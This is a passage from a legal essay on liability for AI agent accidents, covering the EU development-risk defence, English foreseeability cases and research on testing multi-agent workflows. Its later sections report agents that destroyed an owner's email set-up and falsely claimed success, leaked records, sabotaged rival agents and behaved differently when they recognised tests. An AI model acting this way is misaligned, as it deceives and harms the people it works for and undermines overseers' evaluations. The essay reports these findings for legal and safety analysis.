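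The tenant would say that the right date for a kettle is the day of release, but that the developer of a hosted agent must prove that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout the period of control. Recital 52 supports the tenant, because it describes the defence only in terms of the period of control. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case about a fluid that ruined a donated kidney, the Court of Justice also held that judges must interpret makers' defences strictly.

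The tenant seems to have the better argument. If the developer could choose January, the words about control would have almost no effect. Knowledge rarely disappears, so a developer that could prove a defect was undiscoverable throughout its period of control could nearly always prove the same for the day of release. The exception would be a defect that a later update introduced.

The tenant's interpretation also fits the purpose of the defence. In January nobody could have prevented the accident, but from June the developer could have run the new test and sent every customer a repair in the next weekly update.

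This interpretation could be harsh. If the researchers published on Monday and the fans stopped on Tuesday, the developer might lose the defence before it had a chance to act. A court could avoid that result by deciding that one day was too short for the knowledge to become accessible.

Frequent updates also make the developer's interpretation awkward to apply. If the defect arrived in May, when the developer replaced the underlying model, it makes little sense to ask whether scientists could have found it in January, before that model was part of the agent. If the replacement was a substantial modification, then under recital 40 the agent counts as released again in May, and the court would consider what was discoverable then. Minor updates don't have that effect, so the parties could dispute which of the year's 52 updates changed the release date.

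Under French law, a maker once lost the defence if a defect came to light within ten years of release and the maker did not take the necessary steps, such as a recall. In 2002 the Court of Justice held that a country could remove the defence but not change its conditions. If the tenant's interpretation is right, the revised Directive goes further than France did for makers that keep control, because they could lose the defence even if they reacted promptly.

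### Countries that remove the defence

Article 18 of the revised Directive still lets countries hold makers liable for undiscoverable defects. A country may keep an existing measure that does this if it notifies the Commission by the December 2026 deadline. A new or amended measure must cover only specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The country must also send the Commission its draft and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

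Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that by June 2026 nine countries had opted to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. They were Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported the same month that Finland had confirmed it would continue to exclude the defence, and Covington (2025) still listed Finland's draft as excluding it after an update in August.

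CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* describes the exception in Hungary, the first country to adopt its new law. CMS's *Transposition Time* describes the one in Germany's draft of September 2025. Germany has since passed its law, as Januschewsky reported, but the table gives the exception as it stood in the draft. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Luxembourg and Spain had made no known public progress by about September, and France had set up a working group, so the table's entries for these three countries come from their existing laws.

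| Country | Products without the defence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | All products | Draft law keeps the exclusion |
| Luxembourg | All products | No new law published by September |
| Spain | Medicines and food for people | No new law published by September |
| France | Products from the human body, such as blood | No new law published by September |
| Germany | Genetically engineered products; medicines under a separate law | First exception taken from the 2025 draft |
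| Hungary | Medicines used as instructed | New law adopted |

None of these countries has singled out AI. The developer of a ventilation agent could therefore raise the defence against a tenant in Berlin but, under the Finnish draft, not against a tenant in Helsinki.

Even Finland's exclusion of the defence may be open to challenge for software. Article 18 lets a country "maintain" existing measures, but it was disputed whether software counted as a product under the old rules. A developer might argue that removing the defence for software is a new measure, which would have to meet the stricter conditions. Finland could reply that its existing exclusion covers all products and that the Directive has merely clarified what a product is.

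### What the defence does for innovation and insurance

The Rosselli researchers tried to measure the defence's economic effects but found little to measure, since companies rarely used it in court. They contacted 291 companies, associations, experts and government bodies and received 89 responses, including only 24 from the 162 companies and producers' associations. They also conducted interviews and held two workshops.

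Producers and consumer groups disagreed about what would happen without the defence. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), producers gave an average of 1.30 to the statement that removing it would prevent companies from innovating, while consumer groups gave −0.64. Producers also tended to agree that development risks would be impossible to insure (1.10), but consumer groups disagreed (−1.00).

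About 94% of producers said they took no special measures when exporting to Finland or Luxembourg, where they could not use the defence. Insurers did not ask about exports to those countries, although they charged more for exports to North America. Finland scored well above the European average on most measures of innovation in 2002.

This doesn't prove the defence is unnecessary. Finland and Luxembourg are small markets, and a Finnish company could use the defence for products it sold in most other EU countries. In some countries that allowed the defence, victims could rely on other strict rules, such as Italy's on dangerous activities, so the practical difference was smaller than it looked.

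The researchers nevertheless concluded that making companies liable for undiscoverable defects would be extremely costly. They relied mainly on economic theory and what companies told them. They thought stricter liability would encourage small improvements and safer manufacturing but discourage radical innovation and basic research. They also cited work by the economist Kip Viscusi, who found that product liability tends to increase product innovation except where its cost is very high. The study therefore gives some reason to worry about new products with large, uninsurable risks, but little evidence that removing the defence would harm innovation in general.

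The study also found that the defence can discourage safety research when a technology is new, or when a few companies hold most of the knowledge about it. A company is liable only for defects that accessible knowledge could reveal, so it has a reason to avoid investigating possible defects or to keep its findings secret. Both conditions apply to advanced AI agents, because the technology is new and a few developers know far more about their models than outsiders do.

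One of the researchers' proposals would excuse a maker for an undiscoverable defect only if releasing the product had not been reckless and the maker had done reasonable research to find and reduce unknown dangers. Under this rule, the developer of the ventilation agent would need to show what it had done to investigate how its agent behaved with others. Judges would have to decide how much research was enough. The researchers admitted this would be difficult and suggested limiting the rule to accidents with many victims, which would exclude the poisoning of a single tenant.

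## How specifically must the danger have been known?

A landlord sued for negligence will argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, and a developer using the development-risk defence will argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Both arguments depend on how specifically the court describes the danger. Hardly anyone would have predicted that three agents would answer a noise complaint by cutting off the air in a building with a leaking boiler, but anyone who uses AI agents knows that they sometimes do something harmful. Defendants therefore want a detailed description of what went wrong, and claimants want a general one.

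Judges had to choose between such descriptions long before AI agents existed. In negligence cases, they ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the *kind* of harm that occurred, and usually don't require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. They therefore have to decide how broadly to define the kind of harm.

### Oil on the water

In 1921 the English Court of Appeal held that a careless defendant was liable for every direct consequence of its carelessness, foreseeable or not. Dock workers had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The firm that had chartered the ship had to pay, even though nobody could have expected a falling board to cause a spark.

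The Privy Council, which sits in London and at that time heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961). Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, after a ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour in October 1951. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where Morts Dock was refitting another vessel. Morts Dock's manager stopped the welding, asked an oil company whether it was safe to continue, and then let the work resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the flames spread across the water and badly damaged the wharf.

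The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did. Morts Dock would have won if foreseeing "damage to the wharf" had been enough, but it lost because the Privy Council treated fire damage as a separate kind of damage.

The owners of ships damaged in the same fire also sued, in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, and won in 1966. They persuaded the judges that a ship's engineer should have known of a small but real risk that the oil would catch fire. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so ignoring even a small risk was careless. Morts Dock could not safely have argued this, because if the danger of fire was obvious, its own manager had been careless to let the welding resume. Under the law of New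 South Wales at the time, that carelessness would have defeated its claim completely. A business that runs its own AI agents may face a milder version of this dilemma when another firm's agent harms it, because today its own carelessness would usually only reduce its compensation.

### A paraffin lamp and a bath of cyanide

In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and broke, and some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded. The flames rose thirty feet, and the eight-year-old fell into the hole and suffered severe burns.

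The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Post Office's lawyer relied on this, according to *Remoteness of Damages*, an article on the case. He conceded that a small burn might have been foreseeable, but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything expected from a small naked flame. The Scottish courts had accepted that the explosion made the accident unforeseeable.

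The House of Lords reversed the lower courts in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Lord Guest thought an explosion was just one way paraffin can burn someone. Lord Jenkins pointed out that, on the Post Office's argument, a boy could claim if he spilled a lamp over himself and caught fire, but not if the lamp exploded in his face. Lord Pearce warned against demanding too much precision from claimants, because "the facets of misadventure are innumerable".

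Nine months later the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. A worker accidentally knocked the bath's loose asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men went closer to see what had happened. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby, including Doughty. Experiments after the accident showed that the cover's material produced water at that heat, and that the steam had thrown the liquid out. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years.

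Doughty's lawyer argued that the factory knew an object falling into the bath could splash someone, and that the eruption was only a bigger splash. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Doughty lost the £150 the trial judge had awarded.

Both victims suffered burns from something the defendant knew was hot, but only the boy won. Lord Pearce sat in both cases and saw no contradiction. The Post Office knew that a paraffin lamp could set a child on fire, and this one did, though in a strange way. The factory had no reason to suspect that the cover could make the liquid erupt. Given what anyone then knew, it could have lowered the cover into the bath on purpose without being careless, so the judges thought that knocking it in by accident could not be careless either.

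The two decisions are still hard to reconcile completely, because fixing the cover in place would have prevented splashes as well as the eruption. The judges answered that there had hardly been any danger of a splash. The cover slid in from a height of a few inches, and a splash would have travelled about a foot. Doughty seems to have arrived when the cover was already half under.

### Matching the harm to the missing precaution

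Later English cases have reached different results. In *Tremain v Pike* (1969), a farm worker caught a rare disease from rats' urine, and the judge held that this was different in kind from a rat bite or food poisoning. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a London council had left a rotting boat on a housing estate. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The council admitted it should have removed the boat, because a child might have fallen through the planks. The House of Lords held the council liable because it should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt.

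*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) finds that UK courts are often generous to claimants on this point in cases of physical injury. *Jolley* suggests a reason for this generosity. Removing the boat would have prevented both the foreseeable accident and the strange one, and the council had no excuse for leaving it there.

A court can therefore choose the description by asking what the missing precaution was for. Suppose the landlord should have installed the €500 control that keeps the fans on. That control is meant to stop bad air from building up in people's homes, so the court should ask whether the landlord could have foreseen people becoming ill from bad air. It matters little whether an agent, a blown fuse or a caretaker stopped the fans.

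The same approach can protect the landlord. Suppose the landlord's only carelessness was letting the repair agent read every tenant's private messages, which was careless because it put the tenants' privacy at risk. If the agents then stopped the fans for an unrelated reason, the tenant could not win compensation for the poisoning by relying on the privacy failure.

### A known danger that nobody can remove

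The development-risk defence raises the same problem. To use it, a maker must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, but "the defect" could mean either a danger shared by a whole product line or the flaw in the one item that hurt someone.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced this choice in 1995, after a bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child. The likely cause was a hairline crack that the bottler had missed, even though its inspections used the latest technology. The court refused the defence because the industry had long known that refillable bottles could crack and explode. The defence covers only dangers that nobody can discover, so a known danger falls outside it even if nobody can eliminate that danger. The court also limited the defence to design flaws, which excludes a flaw in a single bottle.

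In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English case about hepatitis C, Mr Justice Burton reached a similar result. Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions could pass on a form of hepatitis not caused by either of the two familiar viruses. For at least part of the period in the case, no test could show which bags of blood were infected, but the judge held that this did not excuse the suppliers. Once accessible research has revealed a danger, a maker can no longer use the defence and supplies the product at its own risk.

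Some courts have been more lenient than Burton. Australia copied the European defence, and its Federal Court accepted it in a case about oysters that had given people hepatitis A. Growers knew that oysters could carry the virus, but the only way to test an oyster was to destroy it. The court therefore held that the defect in the oysters people ate could not have been discovered. The Amsterdam court that excused the Sanquin Foundation over HIV in donated blood was also more lenient.

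Critics of the stricter rule can argue that, under the 1985 Directive, the defence turned on whether scientific knowledge allowed anyone to discover "the existence of the defect", and nobody could discover that a particular bag of blood was infected. The rule also leaves suppliers with little they can do to avoid liability except stop supplying, which a blood service can't do. Finally, the defence would depend on how vaguely a judge describes the danger, since almost every product belongs to some group that people know can be dangerous.

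Supporters of the defence argue that a maker can't price or insure against a danger it doesn't know about, which helps explain the rule. A supplier that knows roughly one bag in a hundred is infected can do both. So can the developer that knows its ventilation agent dangerously stops the fans about seven times a year across 20,000 buildings, even if it can't tell which buildings or which nights. A developer that has only heard that agents sometimes behave oddly knows of the danger in a loose sense, but it has no such figure, so the case for refusing it the defence is weaker.

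The Federal Court of Justice came closer to the problem of AI agents in 2009, in the case of the driver who blamed a stroke on his side airbags. Any flaw lay in the design of the system that decided when to fire them, so every car of that model shared it, just as every copy of an agent shares its program. The court held that the defence depended on whether anyone could have discovered the general risk of error that came with the chosen design, not the specific fault. The danger that airbags might fire unnecessarily was already known, so the manufacturer could not use the defence. The case went back to a lower court, where the driver still had to prove that the airbags were defective.

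Under this reasoning, a developer of AI agents would have trouble arguing that a danger was unknown. An agent that mistakes a noise complaint for a reason to stop the fans is much like an airbag controller that mistakes a bumpy verge for a crash. The Advocate General in the 1997 case against the United Kingdom took an even stricter view, that a danger was foreseeable once a single scientist had warned of it, even if everyone else disagreed. Researchers have already published warnings about many of the ways agents can fail.

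Izquierdo Grau would deny AI makers the defence because unpredictability is an implicit risk of their products, but also thinks people exaggerate that unpredictability. A self-driving car bases its decisions on data from its own journeys and from other cars in its fleet, which makes its behaviour easier to anticipate. This is a good reason to doubt a developer who says an ordinary failure was unforeseeable. But if unpredictability in general were enough to defeat the defence, no AI maker could ever use it.

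### Unpredictability as a design choice

American scholars have had a similar argument about negligence. In most states, judges consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. If a judge decides the harm was too unusual, the claim ends before a jury hears it.

Abungu proposes a rule for cases in which someone physically injured by an autonomous agent sues the agent's developer. Judges would treat any injury from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. The victim would still have to show that the developer was careless and that the harm was not too remote a result of that carelessness.

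Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, so that the patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges examine the facts closely at the duty stage, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under Abungu's rule, the family would get past the duty stage, and a jury would consider how carefully the developer had designed and tested the agent.

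Abungu favours the victim mainly because developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. A developer could use a short list of rules or a simple decision tree, which people can read and check, but uses a large neural network instead because the network performs better. When the developer trains the network by reinforcement learning, it specifies what to reward but not how the system should obtain the reward. Abungu argues that a developer who has accepted less predictability in return for better performance shouldn't be able to use the unpredictability as an excuse.

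One objection is that unpredictability comes from the complexity of these systems, not from anyone's decision. Abungu replies that building something so complex is itself a decision. Another objection is that AI companies spend a lot of money trying to understand their models. Abungu regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. A third is that the whole industry builds AI this way. Abungu answers, as Judge Hand might have, that a common practice can still be careless.

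The reply about complexity is stronger for some agents than for others. No decision tree can write a computer program from a sentence of instructions, so a developer selling a product that does this has no predictable alternative. But simple controllers have run ventilation fans for decades, so a developer that replaced one with a language model had a predictable alternative, as did a landlord who bought the new product. Abungu's argument covers only developers, but it applies almost as well to the landlord.

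It shows that the developer took a risk for its own benefit, but it still doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the accident. Taking a risk for one's own benefit is also an argument for strict liability, and Abungu acknowledges that many arguments for strict liability support the proposal too.

### Asking only about the category of harm

Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion without proposing any special rule for AI. Negligence law has only ever required people to foresee a category of harm. A business that relies on an agent knows the agent will sometimes make mistakes and can usually foresee their consequences. A self-driving car may crash, and a tool that reads medical scans may miss a tumour. The court should then ask whether relying on the agent was a reasonable risk, much as it would with a doctor, who isn't negligent merely because a patient dies.

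Herbosch concedes that this depends on agents having fairly specific jobs, and that even the category of harm could become unpredictable as they become more autonomous. That concession matters more for a general assistant with access to someone's email, bank account and computer than for the landlord's workflow. An agent that can only control fans can cause only a few kinds of damage, however strange its reasoning. The tools a deployer gives an agent are therefore a better guide to foreseeable harm than the model's behaviour in tests.

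Gabriel Weil would also have courts use broad categories, but at a later stage. As Abungu explains, Weil would hold a developer liable for a harm if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. This is consistent with his view that negligence claims fail when emergent behaviour causes the harm. A broad category helps a claimant who has already proved carelessness to connect it to an unusual injury, but it doesn't help to prove the carelessness, because a risk as general as "agents may misbehave" doesn't show which precaution was missing.

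Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, is more concerned with who foresees the danger. People are good at predicting one another because they share bodies, experiences and often a culture. They wrongly apply the same intuitions to AI, which sounds human but fails in ways that a human would not. Ordinary users therefore can't be expected to foresee an accident. The developer could learn much more by studying its system, but has little incentive to do so.

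Rane cites a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and should have stepped in. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, so it rejected this argument only in part, although Rane says the jury found it unconvincing.

To reward developers for looking for dangers, Rane would have courts presume that AI does not belong where its decisions could seriously hurt people. A developer could overcome the presumption by publishing a full analysis of its system's behaviour and having independent testers try the system on a representative sample of real uses. It would also have to let others check the data and code, and review any new use of a system that had already passed.

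This would probably have revealed that nobody had tested the ventilation agent alongside other agents. It would help less with rare failures. If the sample missed the one night in a million when the fans stop, the developer would have an excellent published record that showed no sign of the danger.

### "Misbehaviour" as a category

The trial judge in *Doughty* had used a very broad category of danger. He reasoned that because some substances are commonly known to explode in great heat, the factory had to take every possible precaution against dropping anything into the bath that could explode, whether or not anyone knew that it could.

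Lord Justice Diplock objected that the factory, whose business was putting things into the bath, would then be liable for any explosion, however carefully it checked them. The explosion itself would prove that it had put in something that could explode. That would be strict liability under the name of negligence. Lord Justice Harman added that the trial judge had in effect made the factory the insurer of its workers' safety. He accepted that such a rule might be desirable, but said it was not part of English negligence law.

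The same objection applies to the argument that a landlord must pay because agents are known to misbehave. Using agents means letting them take actions that nobody has specified. If the foreseeable danger is that one of those actions will be harmful, then any harmful action counts as foreseeable, and the landlord's tests make no difference to whether it is liable.

Abungu can answer this objection because the proposal uses the broad category only to decide whether the developer owed a duty. Foreseeability still limits liability when the jury considers whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Two scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, think that holding people negligent for unforeseeable harm won't make them more careful. Abungu replies that a developer can't guard against a particular accident it can't foresee, but it may respond by choosing more transparent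 models in general.

The objection is much stronger against a court that uses "misbehaviour" at every stage. Such a court might still reach a fair result, especially if the injured person is poor and the defendant has insurance. But it would be imposing no-fault liability, and it would do better to say so and defend that rule.

### The landlord's accident at three levels of detail

The table shows how the tenant's claims could turn out under three descriptions of the danger, assuming the tenant can prove causation and, in the claim against the developer, a defect.

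| Description of the danger | Negligence claim against the landlord | Development-risk defence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The agents stop the fans because of a noise complaint while a boiler is leaking | Fails, but courts rarely demand this much detail | Might succeed if no available method could have revealed the behaviour |
| Software stops the fans and people become ill from bad air | Probably succeeds if the landlord left out a reasonable safeguard | Probably fails |
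| An agent does something harmful | Adds little, because it doesn't identify a missing safeguard | Always fails |

The landlord would want the court to describe the danger in as much detail as possible, and would point out that none of the 500 recorded scenarios included anything like this. That argument is weak after *Hughes*, where the Post Office had to pay even though nobody foresaw that paraffin would turn to vapour and explode in a manhole. The developer has a slightly better chance with the same description, because it can argue that the defence refers to this defect rather than a wider danger. But it could still lose for the same reason as Mothercare, if a simple test of the three agents together would have revealed the problem.

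A court is most likely to choose the middle description. Landlords know that people need fresh air and that boilers can leak. The landlord's best reply would be that the leak was an outside event. In *Hughes*, Lord Reid discussed an earlier case in which someone had spilled a tea urn over some children. He said that if the ceiling had fallen on the urn, the people in charge would not have been liable merely because they had failed to move the children away. But a leaking boiler is less of an outside event than a falling ceiling, because ventilation is partly meant to remove bad air from appliances. If the landlord could have kept the fans running for €500 a year, the tenant should win.

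Under the middle description, the rule from the airbag case applies to the developer. People knew that automatic controls could switch off equipment at the wrong time, and a design that lets a language model control the fans carries that general risk. A German court would probably refuse the defence for this reason, as would an English judge who followed Burton. A court that preferred the Australian approach might look more closely at the particular defect. The Court of Justice of the European Union has not decided between these approaches, and the revised Directive still refers only to whether anyone could discover "the defectiveness".

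If the danger is described in the broadest terms, the tenant can easily show that the landlord knew agents might cause harm, but still has to name something the landlord should have done about it. The tenant could argue that the landlord shouldn't have used agents at all, which a court would judge by comparing the risks with the benefits. The developer would always lose the defence if the danger were described this broadly, so a court that took seriously the legislators' decision to keep the defence would have to look for a narrower description.

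Even at the middle level, a landlord could not have foreseen some accidents. Suppose the agents had kept the air flowing but pulsed the fans to try to reduce the noise, and the vibration had shaken loose a heavy light fitting, which fell on the tenant. A landlord who knew about stale air and leaking boilers might have had no reason to think of this, and the fixed control would not have prevented it. The landlord would probably escape liability, as the factory did in *Doughty*.

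Engineers have long known that vibration loosens fittings, and that knowledge could defeat the developer's defence even if no software company had thought of it. If the tenant could prove that the agent was defective, the developer could then have to pay for an accident that its customer had no reason to foresee.

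## What testing and research reveal about agent workflows

Whether a court finds an agent's behaviour foreseeable or discoverable depends partly on what researchers had already published and partly on what a test would have shown. Both changed a great deal during 2026.

A defendant is in the weakest position when researchers had already described the failure publicly. The developer can't call it undiscoverable, and the landlord needs a good reason for not having checked. The position is little better when nobody had published the failure but an affordable test would have exposed it. Mothercare lost the development-risk defence in such a case, because anyone could have found the danger by stretching the strap. The developer has a good chance with that defence, and the landlord with the rule against hindsight, only when no available method would have revealed the failure.

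### Failures already in print

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers probed six agents for weaknesses. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and wide control over their own virtual computers. One agent wiped its owner's local email set-up to protect a stranger's secret, because it had no tool for deleting a single email. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the online mailbox. The same agent gave 124 email records to someone who had no right to them. When a researcher asked it to keep watching a file, it started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the set-up was complete.

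A scheduling agent that falsely reported that a building's fans were running again would be repeating one of these failures. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen and did not measure how often. Their evidence is enough to make the danger known, but it is little help in judging whether the danger was large enough to justify an expensive precaution.

They also separate failures that better engineering could fix from failures built into current language models, which can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text they read. That distinction won't help a developer with the development-risk defence, because a court can refuse the defence for a known danger even if nobody can remove it, as the German case about exploding water bottles shows.

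*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also documents conflict between agents. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Every model tested soon treated the other agents as deliberate obstacles and began to sabotage them. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with two older models ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A landlord who tells one agent to reduce noise and another to keep the air fresh has set up a milder version of the same conflict.

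A landlord would not be expected to read all this, but simpler sources exist. On 10 August the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents working across organisations. In September, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and listed common failures, including errors that cascade through connected systems and an agent that deletes files still in use because someone asked it to remove "old" ones. The break-in at Hugging Face had also made the news by then.

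### Teams that miss what one agent would catch

A landlord who tests three agents separately may not learn whether they are safe as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had reported evidence of this by April in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Across 12 consulting and software tasks, their teams of agents achieved more for the business than a single agent but followed ethical rules less closely. The agents focused on their own parts of the job and overlooked limits that applied to the whole.

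In November some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

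With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A lone agent's good result therefore didn't predict how a team would do, nor did a team's good result on one task predict how it would do on another.

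Agents in teams were less likely than lone agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix problems they noticed. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between the lone agent and the team. These differences explained much less of the gap on the news task, and the evidence is observational, so it doesn't establish that the behaviours caused the gap. That uncertainty doesn't affect the legal point, because anyone who ran the finished sepsis program on the patient records could have counted the cases it missed.

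Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each one 20 times per set-up, with up to five models. In one setting, simulated patients with urgent problems contact a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent handling every patient succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 57% when each patient had a separate agent. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 85% and 70%. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed, at least one agent had all the facts showing that the patient was urgent, so lack of information was usually not the reason.

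When GPT-5.6-terra's agents could not message each other directly, some of them stopped responding, and calls from at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients went unanswered. None of those 63 patients got an appointment in time. No other tested model left a call unanswered, so a clinic that had tested a different model would not have seen this failure.

Some of the remedies took little effort. Three extra instructions, including one not to fob urgent patients off with an alternative, raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios. In a negligence claim, omitting such instructions would count against a clinic much as omitting the €500 fan control counts against the landlord.

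*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests that a tester could not always find such problems by watching each agent closely. In that experiment, nine agents shared two services. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether they all received the same random number or each received a different one. The effect was visible only in the amount of work the group completed, which differed greatly between the two conditions.

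Testing whole teams costs more than testing single agents. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to run 74 of their scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents, or about 46 million per scenario. At an assumed price of €2 per million tokens, running one scenario once would cost €92, and running it twenty times would cost €1,840. Some of those scenarios involved dozens of agents, so testing the landlord's three should cost less. A developer could hardly argue that it couldn't afford this, and even a landlord might find that hard to argue.

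### Eight steps and 100 million sequences

No amount of testing would cover everything, though. Suppose the landlord's agents take eight steps in a night and choose from ten actions at each one. There are then 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences, and 500 tests cover at most 0.0005% of them. Trying them all at one test per second would take more than three years, even without varying the weather, the tenants' messages or the state of the boiler.

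A tester doesn't need to try every sequence that leads to the same danger, so the 0.0005% doesn't prove that the assessment was hopeless, though a claimant's lawyer might argue that it does. If one of the ten actions is switching off the fans, about 57 million of the sequences include it. The tester can start with that action and look for situations in which the agents might choose it.

Suppose tenants complain about noise on one night in 1,000, and the agents respond to one complaint in ten by stopping the fans. The failure then happens on one night in 10,000, so 500 simulated nights picked at random have only about a 5% chance of including it. If every simulated night includes a complaint, 50 nights are enough for a 99.5% chance. Testers can therefore find a very rare failure with few simulations if they think to include its trigger.

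Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the evidence from a well-aimed test with the evidence from general test questions. If a test catches a dangerous system nine times out of ten and wrongly flags a safe one once in ten, a single clean result multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to improve the odds as much using general questions on which the dangerous system misbehaves once in 1,000 tries and the safe one half as often.

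The number of tests is therefore a poor way for a court to measure care. Fifty tests aimed at the fans would be better evidence of care than the landlord's 500 scenarios, in which the agents never instructed one another.

### What 500 clean runs show

Suppose that next time the landlord runs the whole workflow on 500 simulated nights that fairly represent real ones, and it never fails. The landlord can then be 95% confident that the workflow fails on fewer than about 0.6% of nights, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials.

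This helps rule out a common failure but is weak evidence about rare ones. If the developer relied on the same 500 nights for an agent it sold to 20,000 buildings, a shutdown rate just under 0.6% would still mean almost 120 shutdowns every night.

Even this conclusion depends on conditions that Kaur sets out. The runs must be roughly independent. If the 500 nights were 50 scenarios repeated ten times, and the repeats always gave the same result, the landlord would have only 50 independent results and the limit would rise to about 6%. Agents built on the same model can be surprisingly alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their project the same name.

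The tests must also resemble real use, and the results must reflect how the system behaves elsewhere. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results make it look safer than it is.

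One method for predicting a new model's behaviour takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. It was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models. For types of forbidden content whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

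But one prediction was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The researchers predicted that this would happen 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but it happened 35.2 times, about 21 times as often. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. If a developer with that much data can be so wrong after a small mismatch, a landlord can't assume that the 0.6% limit still holds once someone has replaced the model or connected a new tool.

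### What no available method would reveal

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. Kaur argues that, for failures rarer than a certain rate, no general test of a practical size can provide useful evidence of safety, and that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of running ever larger tests.

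A developer relying on the development-risk defence has to prove more than that the failure was rare, because a targeted test might still have found it. It would have to show that nobody had published the danger, that nothing pointed to the trigger, and that no simulation could have reproduced the conditions. The defence is most plausible when the failure involves an outside agent. For example, the ventilation agent might exchange messages with an electricity supplier's agent, whose workings are secret, and start reducing the airflow only after weeks of bargaining over prices. The tenant would reply that the developer could have tested its agent against a stand-in for the supplier's.

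New research can also remove a failure from this group. The calculator trick first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their method would have exposed it before release. They published the method in July 2026, so a developer who now releases a similar chatbot can't say that no such method exists. The method is harder to use for agents because testers must also simulate the tools. But when the researchers did this for OpenAI's coding agents, another model did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones.

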